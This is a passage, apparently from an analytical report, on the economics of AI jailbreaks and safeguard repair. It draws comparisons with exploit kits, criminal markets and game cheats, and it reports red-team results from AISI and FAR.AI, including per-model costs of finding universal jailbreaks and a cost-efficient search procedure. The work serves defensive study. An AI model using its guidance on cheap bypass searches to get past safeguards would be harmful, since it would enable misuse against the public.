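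- the developer repairs whatever turns up before the next round;
- later changes never undo an earlier repair.

Under these conditions, the developer will close every gap with probability 1, and the expected number of rounds is at most N/ε. Each round leaves a given attack unrepaired with probability at most 1 − ε, so the attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that any of the N attacks survives t rounds is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^t, which approaches zero as t grows.

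With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, N/ε gives a very loose limit of 100,000 rounds. Adding up the survival probabilities gives an average of at most about 790 rounds, which is 15 years at one round a week or about a month at one round an hour. Cheap automated testing could therefore make it practical to find all the attacks. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, while doubling the chance of finding each one roughly halves the total. A developer therefore gains more from tests that reach unfamiliar attacks than from keeping the list of attacks short.

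Repairs that block a whole family of attacks help even more. Suppose each round tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that was tried, the developer needs about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair blocks a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. Anderson hoped for this kind of repair, a single fix that removes many bugs. How many attacks one repair blocks is probably the most important thing to know about any particular safeguard, but it is hard to know in advance, since a filter that blocks one wording of a request may not block a paraphrase.

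The three conditions are hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training, which would violate the condition that repairs last. They also note that a tool can report a flaw that doesn't exist, and that a developer can wrongly believe a repair worked. If repairs fail half the time, the wait roughly doubles. Repairs that don't last are worse, because the developer may never finish.

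The list of attacks may not be fixed either. When a developer lets a model read longer texts or use new tools, new attacks become possible. Suppose the list is endless and the developer blocks the next attack on it each round. Every attack is eventually blocked for good, but infinitely many still work after any given round, so an attacker who keeps looking can always hope to find one.

### The price of putting attackers off

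A developer who can't close every gap may still be able to make searching for gaps a waste of money. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it and responds. The developer chooses how fast to find gaps before attackers use them, m, and how fast to repair them afterwards, μ. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Searching isn't worth the cost if

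mμ ≥ θ,

where θ is the value of a working bypass per unit of time, multiplied by how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and divided by the cost of that effort. Cheaper attack tools raise θ, so the developer has to find gaps faster, repair them faster, or both.

Let κ be the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit and η the cost of raising the repair rate by one unit. If the developer starts with rates m₀ and δ and has to improve both, the least it can spend to deter the attacker is

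2√(κηθ) − κm₀ − ηδ.

The table applies this formula to one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, then makes different activities ten times cheaper. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks, so the amounts do not represent dollars.

| What becomes ten times cheaper | Least cost of deterring the attacker |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 |
| Attack only | 12.06 |
| Attack and discovery | 3.12 |
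| Attack, discovery and repair | 1.21 |

If all three become cheaper, deterrence costs less than half as much as before, although the developer has to find and repair gaps about three times as fast. If the other two become cheaper but repair stays expensive, deterrence costs slightly more than it did at the start. So in this model, who gains from cheap software depends largely on whether repair gets cheaper too. In ordinary software, review and testing have lagged behind the writing of code, which suggests that repair may be the slowest of the three to get cheaper.

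The good result in the last row depends partly on the type of attacker. In this game, a bypass is worth more the longer it works, as it would be for someone selling a tool, so the developer can make it less attractive through either discovery or repair. Someone who needs only one success gets the whole benefit before any repair begins, so only faster discovery can deter them. As the attacker's costs fall, the discovery rate has to rise by the same factor. If attack and discovery both become ten times cheaper, the developer needs ten times as much discovery at a tenth of the price, so its total discovery cost stays the same.

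Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan find that when attacks are very cheap, the developer's best choice can be to tolerate them and spend only on faster repair. In one such case, an attacker had access for an average of 0.79 units of time when the developer could invest only in discovery, and 0.30 when it could invest in repair. The developer's total cost, including losses, fell from 6.57 to 4.10.

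Better defences can also lead attackers to invest more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI partly to wear down whatever protection is in place, so the more protection there is, the more they gain by investing in AI. This is a weak argument against building safeguards, because in Majumdar and Chavan's game attackers may also search harder when discovery improves, yet their chance of success never rises as a result. *The Adversarial Discount* also includes a fixed cost that attackers pay to start using AI. If that cost falls, people who had stayed out may find it worthwhile to start.

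### How each side spreads its costs

So far each defender has faced the attacker alone. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier considers an attacker with many targets. An attacker who finds a flaw in a common program can use it against everyone who runs that program, which spreads the cost of finding it over many victims. Defenders can also spread the cost of their searches by sharing what they find. If they don't, each has to pay for its own search, and defence becomes far more expensive.

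Sharing takes organisation, which is one reason Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, expect harmful uses of AI to be easier than protective ones. Someone exploiting one weakness needs less coordination than a group trying to close every weakness. Shared defensive tools may also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this risk with software for finding vulnerabilities, and warns that such tools can shift the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways.

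A developer doesn't need other firms' cooperation to protect its own hosted model. Sharing becomes a problem only when a jailbreak for one developer's model also works on another's.

Schneier's more original argument is that cheap code will help defenders by making software more varied. If people have an AI write programs just for them, an attacker usually can't get the code to study, and a flaw in one program can't be used against the others. Suppose a flaw costs $10,000 to find. If 100 firms use the same program, the attacker pays $100 per firm. If each firm has its own program, the attacker pays $10,000 per firm, and AI would have to make the search 100 times cheaper to bring that back down to $100. Schneier admits that today's AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities, so for now some flaws would be quick to find.

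This argument applies less clearly to AI safeguards. A developer could use cheap code to build several different filters and change them often, so that a bypass that works one day might fail the next. That would shorten L in the seller's break-even condition. But millions of users share the same model behind the filters, and a bypass that works on the model works for all of them. Training a different model for every customer would cost far too much. Each new filter would also need its own testing.

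Schneier also expects attackers to adapt. Once AI has removed the easy flaws, those that remain will be more valuable, and attackers who find one will either use it sparingly to avoid detection or use it as widely as possible before a patch arrives. Others will target people instead of software, by tricking them or stealing their passwords. For an AI developer, this would mean fewer jailbreaks and more stolen accounts.

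### Why earlier falls in cost did not settle the matter

Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Criminals still operate on the internet but have not overwhelmed it. One could conclude that cheap technology helps criminals and defenders about equally, and that AI will probably do the same. This argument often includes the claim that the rate of deaths in war has shown no clear trend since 1400, despite enormous changes in weapons.

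The figures for war are weak evidence. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. If attacking became easier, governments might fight more wars, or they might spend more on defence and fight about as many as before.

The record of computer security is harder to dismiss, and anyone who predicts a sudden collapse should explain why none happened during earlier falls in cost. But harm can stay level while the cost of preventing it rises. In the calculation based on Gordon and Loeb's formula, a tenfold change on both sides left the expected loss unchanged at $200,000, but the defender paid nearly twice as much to keep it there. A trend over one range of costs is also weak evidence about the next, because the table for Paddy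 and Brian shows that the attacker's advantage can grow for a long time and then vanish.

One explanation for past stability is that countries both attack and defend, so a technology that makes attacks easier strengthens and threatens each of them. This doesn't apply to bypass tools, because the developers who protect AI models are not the people who sell jailbreaks. A gain for either group would not be offset in the same way.

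### Defenders who adopt late

In every model described so far, the defender notices the threat and spends sensibly on it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most organisations don't do this. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Large technology companies may use AI to check all their software, but firms that take months to install free updates are unlikely to do the same soon.

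Murphy and Stone argue that such firms were mostly safe because nobody bothered to attack them. An attack needed skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a good living legally. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of bringing in $5,000, making it worth $100 on average. Nobody will try it if it takes $500 of an expert's time, but somebody will if an AI agent can do it for $20. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise argues that when attempts are cheap, a few successes pay for all the failures, so many targets that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking.

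Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result, in which defenders eventually catch up, is reassuring only if defenders use the cheap tools. If attackers increase their effort and defenders don't, attackers find more flaws and defenders never catch up. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest more only after an attack has done serious damage.

The argument applies to AI safeguards in a modified form, because users of a hosted model can't delay its repairs. The late adopters are more likely to be smaller developers, or companies that build a product on somebody else's model and have no staff to watch for misuse. Some may have relied on being too obscure for anyone to write a bypass, and a lower development cost weakens that protection in the way Murphy and Stone describe. With the same customers and running costs as before, the $2,000 tool that only breaks even against a developer who patches in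 five weeks would make a profit of $18,800 against one who takes a year.

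## What exploit kits and crime services showed about cheap attack tools

Attack software became cheap once before, around 2010, when developers began renting it out. An exploit kit is a packaged set of attacks on known flaws in web browsers and add-ons such as Flash and Java. Someone with a kit could attack browsers without understanding the flaws. Kits had existed since at least 2006, but developers usually sold them outright. Blackhole appeared in 2010, and its developer also rented it out for short periods (Doyle, 2013, *Blackhole exploit kit author arrested*).

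Exploit kits and crime services are probably the nearest thing to a natural experiment on cheap attack tools. The comparison is imperfect because rental divided the development cost among many customers, whereas AI lowers the cost itself. The effect on buyers is similar, because people without programming skills can afford tools that used to require a skilled programmer.

### The trade around Blackhole

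*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes four groups that made money from exploit kits. A kit's developer wrote and updated the software and, for renters, ran the server. The renter supplied the malware that the kit would install and had to direct people's browsers to the kit. Traffic sellers provided those visits from hacked websites, or from ordinary sites whose owners took a fee. Instead of using a kit themselves, some criminals bought infected machines from services that arranged everything, then used the machines to steal bank details, send spam or sell fake antivirus software.

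*Inside Black Hole part 1* (Szappanos, 2012) reproduced the seller's price list. A 24-hour trial cost $50, a week $200 and four weeks $500. Customers with their own server could license the software for $1,500 a year, with free updates. The prices did not change between 2010 and 2012, although the kit's developer released about ten versions in that time.

Suppose a renter pays $500 to use the kit for four weeks and attracts 100,000 visits. One service paid site owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits. At $2 per thousand, the traffic costs $200. Grier and colleagues cite screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showing that 9% to 14% of attacks succeeded. At 10%, the renter gets 10,000 infected machines for 7 cents each, including 5 cents for the kit. With a free kit, each machine would have cost 2 cents. At these prices, the cost of the software can't have put off many people who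 knew how to make money from an infected machine.

Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to figures from the security firm Group-IB reported by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013). That is less than $50 a month per customer. A hundred full-time renters would have brought in the same amount, so most customers must have rented briefly, held yearly licences or stopped paying.

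Newly discovered software flaws were the expensive part of an exploit kit. Paunch worked with a broker who announced a budget of $100,000 to buy them, equal to two months of Blackhole's reported income. The newest flaws went into a second kit, Cool, which cost $10,000 a month. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that once people knew Cool was using a flaw, the same flaw soon appeared in Blackhole. Customers were therefore paying largely for how long an attack was likely to keep working. Attacks that defenders already knew about sold for a twentieth of the price.

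In May 2011 somebody leaked a copy of Blackhole, and anyone could download it for free. SC Magazine's *BlackHole exploit kit now available for free* reported experts' warnings that this would make it cheaper to become a cybercriminal. Some expected a flood of imitations, but none came. Szappanos attributes this to the author's scrambling of the code. After a lot of work, Szappanos could read most of it but could not turn it back into a program that ran. The leaked version was also about six months old and came without updates. An AI agent might now get past the scrambling, since agents can rebuild some programs just by watching how they behave. But the copy would still contain old attacks, and its owner would have to find or buy new ones.

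### How widely criminals used kits

Grier and colleagues started with 77,000 web addresses that Google had identified as malicious in the spring of 2012. They worked out which site had delivered each attack and which kit, if any, it was running. They also collected more than 10,000 different malicious programs, some from a second list of Blackhole and Phoenix sites, and ran them on isolated machines to see what they did.

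Blackhole was running on 29% of the sites that delivered attacks, and the next most common kit, Incognito, on 13%. These shares are minimums, because another 45% of the sites served a malware file directly and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. Attacks through the browser installed at least 32 families of malware, and Blackhole spread more of the leading families than any other kit. By comparison, the malicious e-mail attachments in the study mostly carried worms that were nearly nine years old and no longer had working control servers. Cheap rental had evidently attracted many of the most active criminals of the time.

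Defenders reacted quickly, but mostly against the web addresses used in the attacks. Half of the sites that delivered the attacks disappeared within 2.5 hours, while the hacked pages that sent visitors to them lasted a median of 44 days. Google's blocklist included only 22% of the delivering sites, generally the longer-lived ones, and took a median of 17 hours to add them. Kit users had to keep changing addresses, and they did so because new ones were cheap and the flaws in people's browsers remained. An AI developer who closes accounts without fixing the weakness in its safeguards may likewise see attackers return, unless a new account costs much more than a new web address did.

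### Arrests, and browsers that updated themselves

Russian police arrested Paunch, the author of the Blackhole exploit kit, and a dozen others in October 2013. As the news spread, a service that disguised Blackhole's code was already offline, according to Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013). Paunch later received a seven-year sentence, KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported. The arrest damaged Blackhole itself. According to a later note in Sophos' *Is the Blackhole exploit kit finished?* (2013), use of Blackhole had faded. The note also lists Neutrino among the other kits.

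But the trade continued after Blackhole. Soon after the arrest, the broker who had bought flaws for Paunch announced a budget of $450,000 to build a new kit. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) lists six kits that were using flaws discovered that year. Grier and colleagues had expected this, because several rivals were already in business and could take on the customers of any kit that closed.

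Exploit kits declined in the second half of the 2010s, probably more because of changes to browsers than because of arrests. Chrome had updated itself in the background since its launch in 2008, and other browsers later did the same. Chrome stopped running the Java plug-in in 2015. According to Trend Micro, kits attacked Flash more often than any other software, and more than a billion systems had it installed. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020.

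An arrest removed one seller, but the others could still exploit the same flaws. Once a browser stopped running Flash, no seller could use Flash to attack it. Automatic updates also shortened the time that attacks on the remaining software kept working. In the seller's break-even condition, arrests raise the running cost, r, because the remaining sellers have more to fear, while updates reduce L, the length of time a tool works.

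The timing fits this explanation but can't prove it, because several changes happened within a few years. Criminals could also switch to fraudulent e-mails and attachments, which don't need a browser flaw, so some of the decline in kits may have been a change of method with little reduction in crime.

### The parts that nobody sold

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to people who would otherwise have to supply their own. If every part of a criminal business were for sale, cheap tools would let almost anyone start one. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Plug and Prey?* with data from 2011 to 2017 on eight anonymous markets, which are websites where strangers trade illegal goods without learning each other's names. The eight included Silk Road and AlphaBay.

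The researchers first divided the main kinds of profitable cybercrime into 13 components that a criminal might want to buy, such as malware, hosting or a way to turn stolen card details into cash. They then trained a classifier, mainly on 1,500 listings they had labelled by hand, and used it to sort about 44,000 listings. They counted each customer review as a sale, so their totals are minimums. They found no offers for three components: customer support, malicious JavaScript, and code that alters a bank's web page on the victim's screen. The table gives their results for the other ten.

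| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashing out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 | $14.85 |
| Websites and internet connections | 664 | $286,000 | $8.72 |
| E-mail lists and spam | 550 | $97,000 | $7.34 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 | $9.90 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 | $5.45 |
| Botnets (networks of infected machines) | 125 | $47,000 | $14.73 |
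| Exploits (attacks on software flaws) | 115 | $18,000 | $5.26 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,000 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 | $5.70 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 | $16.40 |

Cashing out made up 93% of the revenue. Malware, botnets, exploits, remote-access tools and malicious apps together brought in about $151,000 over six years, less than 2% of the total. Customers spent $2.6 million on written guides, which van Wegberg and colleagues count separately as retail goods. Many buyers seem to have been short of knowledge and ways to get paid, and cheaper code does not by itself make either of those cheaper.

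Exploit kits may have sold well elsewhere despite the low figure for exploits. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that anonymous markets suit single purchases of standard goods, and that subscriptions, which Blackhole's author relied on for income, sell better elsewhere. The most valuable exploits are also sold privately. A $5 exploit was probably old and in little demand.

Their evidence from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is harder to dismiss. The FBI estimated that ransomware brought in more than $1 billion in 2016, while sales of all criminal components on these markets came to about $2 million that year. The markets offered both malware and cash-out services. If those had been enough to start a ransomware business, the profits should have attracted many newcomers, and component sales should have soared. Sales grew, but not nearly that fast. The researchers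 conclude that outsourcing still had bottlenecks, and suggest that successful groups made the difficult components themselves or got them from people they trusted.

### Fraud among the sellers

Criminal buyers and sellers struggle to trust each other because neither can go to the police. Before Blackhole existed, Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that open criminal markets were full of cheats and moved much less money than people supposed. They were writing about chat channels where strangers advertised stolen card numbers, fraud kits and spamming tools.

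Their argument applies the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Suppose a product's quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer will pay up to 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. But if they can't, and the going price is p, only items with a quality below p are for sale, and their average quality is p/2. A buyer will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than p at any price, so nothing sells.

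Real criminal markets don't collapse completely, but Herley and Florêncio think cheats impose something like a tax on every deal. Suppose a stolen card number sells for $3.50, a genuine one would bring in $35, and buyers expect to double their money. If a share x of the numbers is worthless, then

35 × (1 − x) = 7,

which makes x 80%. The inputs are guesses, but the argument explains why anyone would sell access to thousands of dollars for the price of a coffee. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers that people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes. Some fraud kits secretly sent whatever they stole back to their authors.

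Blackhole was valuable software, and its author rented it to more than a thousand customers. This runs against Herley and Florêncio's expectation that the profitable work would move into gangs whose members already knew each other, leaving the open market to beginners and the people who cheat them. Renting probably worked because customers could judge the software for themselves. A trial cost $50, and SC Magazine described a control panel that showed how often each attack had succeeded, by browser and country. A dishonest seller might have faked the panel, but the renter would soon have noticed that no infected machines were reporting in. The author also had more to gain from honesty, because a satisfied customer might pay the $500 fee every month rather than just once.

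The argument still holds for goods that a buyer can't test and buys only once. *Trusting the Untrustworthy* (Greene, 2024) starts from the same problem and finds that traders in illicit markets still have ways to cooperate. For AI, this suggests that distrust will hold back one-off sales of jailbreaks more than rented access to a tool that customers can try first. Fast patching might add to this distrust, since a buyer whose jailbreak fails on the second day can't easily tell whether the seller lied or the developer fixed the flaw.

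Fraud among criminals does little to protect their victims, because people who buy poor tools and never make a profit can still cause a great deal of trouble. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million e-mails and made 28 sales, worth $2,731.88. The sender earned almost nothing, but other people still had to filter, store and delete the messages.

### Game cheats as a measure of defences

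If sellers can win customers' trust, their prices might indicate how good a defence is. The best evidence comes from video games. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines cheats for online shooting games. These cheats let players see opponents through walls or aim automatically, and anti-cheat software is designed to block them. Customers rent the cheats for $10 to $240 a month.

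The researchers wrote 14 tests of anti-cheat protection, such as whether it detected altered game files, and ran them on 11 popular games. They ranked the games by the results and compared the ranking with average cheat prices on 21 websites. The correlation was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 11 games, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably strong, but the exact figure is uncertain. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats (−0.10), which is evidence against the idea that sellers simply charge more where there are more customers.

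Cheats for better-protected games also tended to be less reliable. Over 37 days, the researchers recorded which cheats nine sites listed as working. Cheats for Valorant, the best-protected game, were listed as working 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1, the least protected. The correlation between protection and working time was −0.765, with a wider interval of about −0.94 to −0.31. Battlefield 2042 had the third-best protection, but its cheats were listed as working 88% of the time.

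Selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, although game companies have won some lawsuits. Sellers take credit cards and advertise openly, so their prices include little for the risk of arrest and should reflect technical difficulty more clearly than Blackhole's did. The researchers found no scams on the popular sites, which publish customer reviews and usually say which cheats are working. They estimate that 80 such sites take between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. The estimate is rough, based on visitor numbers and typical online shopping rates, but payment records from one court case showed more sales of one cheat than this method would have predicted.

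The tests covered only software on the player's computer. Companies also look for suspicious play on their own servers. If games with strong software are also strict in other ways, some of the effect attributed to the software may come from those other measures. Players of some games may also be willing to pay more for cheats.

A cheat's price can be much lower than the cost of breaking the protection, because many customers share that cost. A thousand customers paying $100 a month bring in $100,000 a month, which could fund a lot of development. Prices can show which of two defences is harder to get past, or whether one is getting weaker, but not what a determined attacker working alone would have to spend. An AI developer who tracks the black-market price of jailbreaks, as in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, is measuring how affordable misuse is for a novice, which helps estimate how many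 novices will try.

### One service or millions of browsers

The biggest difference between a browser in 2012 and a hosted AI model is who installs the repair. Suppose a flaw affects 100 million browsers, and each week a tenth of the people who still have it install the update. After half a year, about 6.5 million browsers are still vulnerable. In total, attackers get as much opportunity as if all 100 million had stayed vulnerable for ten weeks. If automatic updates reach nine-tenths of the remaining browsers each week, this falls to about 1.1 weeks. With a hosted model, one fix protects every user at once. Open-weight models are harder to repair than the browsers were, because people who downloaded one to misuse it don't want the update.

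Blackhole's business depended on people who hadn't updated their software. Its author could sell an attack for months after the software company had fixed the flaw, and moving old attacks from Cool to Blackhole made sense only because they still worked on many machines. A seller of jailbreaks for a hosted model can't keep selling one after the company blocks it, unless it also works on another company's model.

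However, a developer can't fix a bypass it doesn't know about. Owners of infected computers wanted to get rid of the malware, and antivirus companies could study what they found. A person using a jailbreak wants it to work and has no reason to report it, so the developer has to discover it through its own monitoring and testing. This may take much longer than deploying the fix.

Online games are a closer comparison to AI services than browsers are, because the player is the attacker and the company can ban accounts and make everyone update before the next match. One small update to The Finals stopped half the cheats tracked by Collins and colleagues from working within a day. A larger update a few days later took five cheats offline, but all five were back within a week. Sellers had cheats for all 11 games studied. Central patching seems to make bypasses more expensive and less reliable without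 eliminating them, at least while enough customers will pay for new ones.

The bottlenecks in the older markets apply only to some kinds of AI misuse. A fraudster who uses AI to write convincing messages still has to reach victims and collect their money, so free software removes only part of the cost. Someone who wants a model to explain how to do something dangerous doesn't need web traffic or a way to cash out. Bypassing the safeguards may be that person's main obstacle to getting an answer, although acting on the answer can be far harder.

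Arrests may also achieve less against sellers of bypass tools than they did against Blackhole. Exploit kits needed expensive software flaws and constant maintenance, which favoured a few large sellers. One arrest in 2013 disrupted Blackhole, which had held more than a quarter of the market. If cheaper development brings in more sellers of bypass tools, arresting one would affect fewer customers.

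## What testers spend to break safeguards

Websites that rent out game cheats post their prices, but nobody publishes a reliable price list for jailbreaks. The nearest substitute is a controlled test in which researchers try to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how many hours its experts need, while FAR.AI records how much it spends on sending requests to the model.

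### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it compares safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. In one comparison of two leading models released six months apart, an expert got past the first model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so AISI describes the change as a 40-fold increase in effort. It expects a novice would need far longer.

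AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At that top salary and 1,800 hours a year, labour costs about $108 an hour, so the time spent breaking the first model cost about $18 and the second about $760. The true cost is higher, because these figures leave out computing, overheads and the years the experts spent learning the work. A well-funded group could afford many times $760, but it might have more trouble finding a skilled person willing to help.

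The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends heavily on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, the staff who play the part of attackers, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies said recent models from different companies took the team between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones, according to FAR.AI's summary of the talk, although AISI also found poorly defended hosted models that it could break about as quickly.

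AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work each company has put into its safeguards. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Since engineering work seems to matter much more than general ability, anything that makes that work cheaper could make models harder to break, at least at companies that choose to do it.

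Each of these times comes from one team's work on one system, and Davies calls time a rough metric. A tester who had recently broken a similar safeguard might have needed half the time. The 40-fold increase is probably too large to be mostly luck, but the exact figure is unreliable.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results don't show whether the best safeguards have become harder to break since the seven-hour test, which concerned biology. Still, six hours is far more than the 10 minutes Davies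 gave for subjects outside biology, which suggests that at least one company has extended its stronger protections to hacking. Since February 2026 AISI has also had an automated search method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems with less human labour.

### 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI's test relied mostly on software from the start. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built complete attacks from a set of 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. These components form more than 100 million valid combinations. In July 2026, the team tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, plus 500 that an experienced tester had chosen by hand.

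The test covered five areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the full set in at least one area.

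| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The average cost is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that the testers spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's average is based on only 18 successes, so chance could have affected it substantially. A standard 95% interval runs from about $180 to $440 for Gemini and from $46 to $74 for Grok. The intervals don't overlap, so Grok was clearly cheaper to break.

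Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, it was 46% compared with 2%. But the expert's advantage was mostly at weak points that random search had already exposed, so a developer could find many of them without hiring an expert. The prices in the table don't include the expert's time.

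A $58 jailbreak doesn't necessarily work in every area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the impression that this one does, but none of the 1,500 attacks met the threshold for Grok 4.5 in biology. The expert's attacks had included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. This fits AISI's finding that companies protect biology first. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood every attack.

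The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. A program classified each response as harmful or harmless. In a comparison with human reviewers, it missed 24% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones. An attack that worked on 90% of requests could therefore have scored about 69% and fallen below the threshold.

### From test results to an expected cost

An attacker needs only one jailbreak. If Grok's 63 were all minor variations on a single idea, finding the first might be harder than the average suggests. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker should expect to spend before finding one that works reliably. Their formula multiplies four quantities:

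expected cost = c × n × m × d.

Here c is the price of one request, n is the average number of requests used to test each attack, and m is the average number of attacks tried before one succeeds. The term d corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if all the successful attacks are different and rises as they overlap more.

The formula assumes that the attacker gives each attack a quick test of eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors get a full test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an attack that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. If a share s of attacks survives the quick test, then

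n = 8 + 95s.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents and one attack in ten passes the quick test, so that each attack uses 17.5 requests on average. If one attack in 50 passes the full test and near-duplicates double the number of attacks the attacker must try, the search takes 17.5 × 50 × 2 = 1,750 requests and costs $87.50. Without the quick test, it would take 10,300 requests and cost $515.

The table gives the actual estimates.

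| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The cost estimates depend heavily on the method used. Cyber was Grok's weakest area by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak, but by expected cost it was the most expensive of the four areas where testers found jailbreaks, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close copies of each other. Without the quick test, the expected costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. However, the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking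 is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

When no attack works, the formula gives an infinite cost, so the testers used a statistical rule to set a lower bound. If a share p of all possible attacks works, the chance that N random ones all fail is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is about 3. After 1,000 failures, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 attacks in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would need more than about 333 tries on average. Multiplying that number by the cost per try gives the lower bound in dollars.

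This bound depends on how thoroughly the testers searched. If they had tried ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, it would have risen to about $142,000 without any change to the model. Claude Fable 5 has the same bound as Grok in biology, but the two may not be equally well defended. The bound also applies to the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If the true average cost were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,420.

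The bound also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out some more powerful attacks. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours. At $108 an hour, even a full day's labour would cost less than $900, plus an unknown amount for computing. OpenAI had blocked those jailbreaks before the release, so FAR.AI probably tested a repaired model, in which case the two results don't conflict. A skilled team can evidently get much more for its money than it would from random search.

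### Newer models

For models released since July, companies and testers have mostly published success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average for Gemini 4 Neon and 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, a model that blocks one attack will probably block similar ones, and a single success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

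In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to count only the models' own refusals, and OpenAI's filters may have stopped some of the requests the models didn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessors, but doesn't report the hours or dollars testers spent, so it can't be compared with the earlier tests on those measures.

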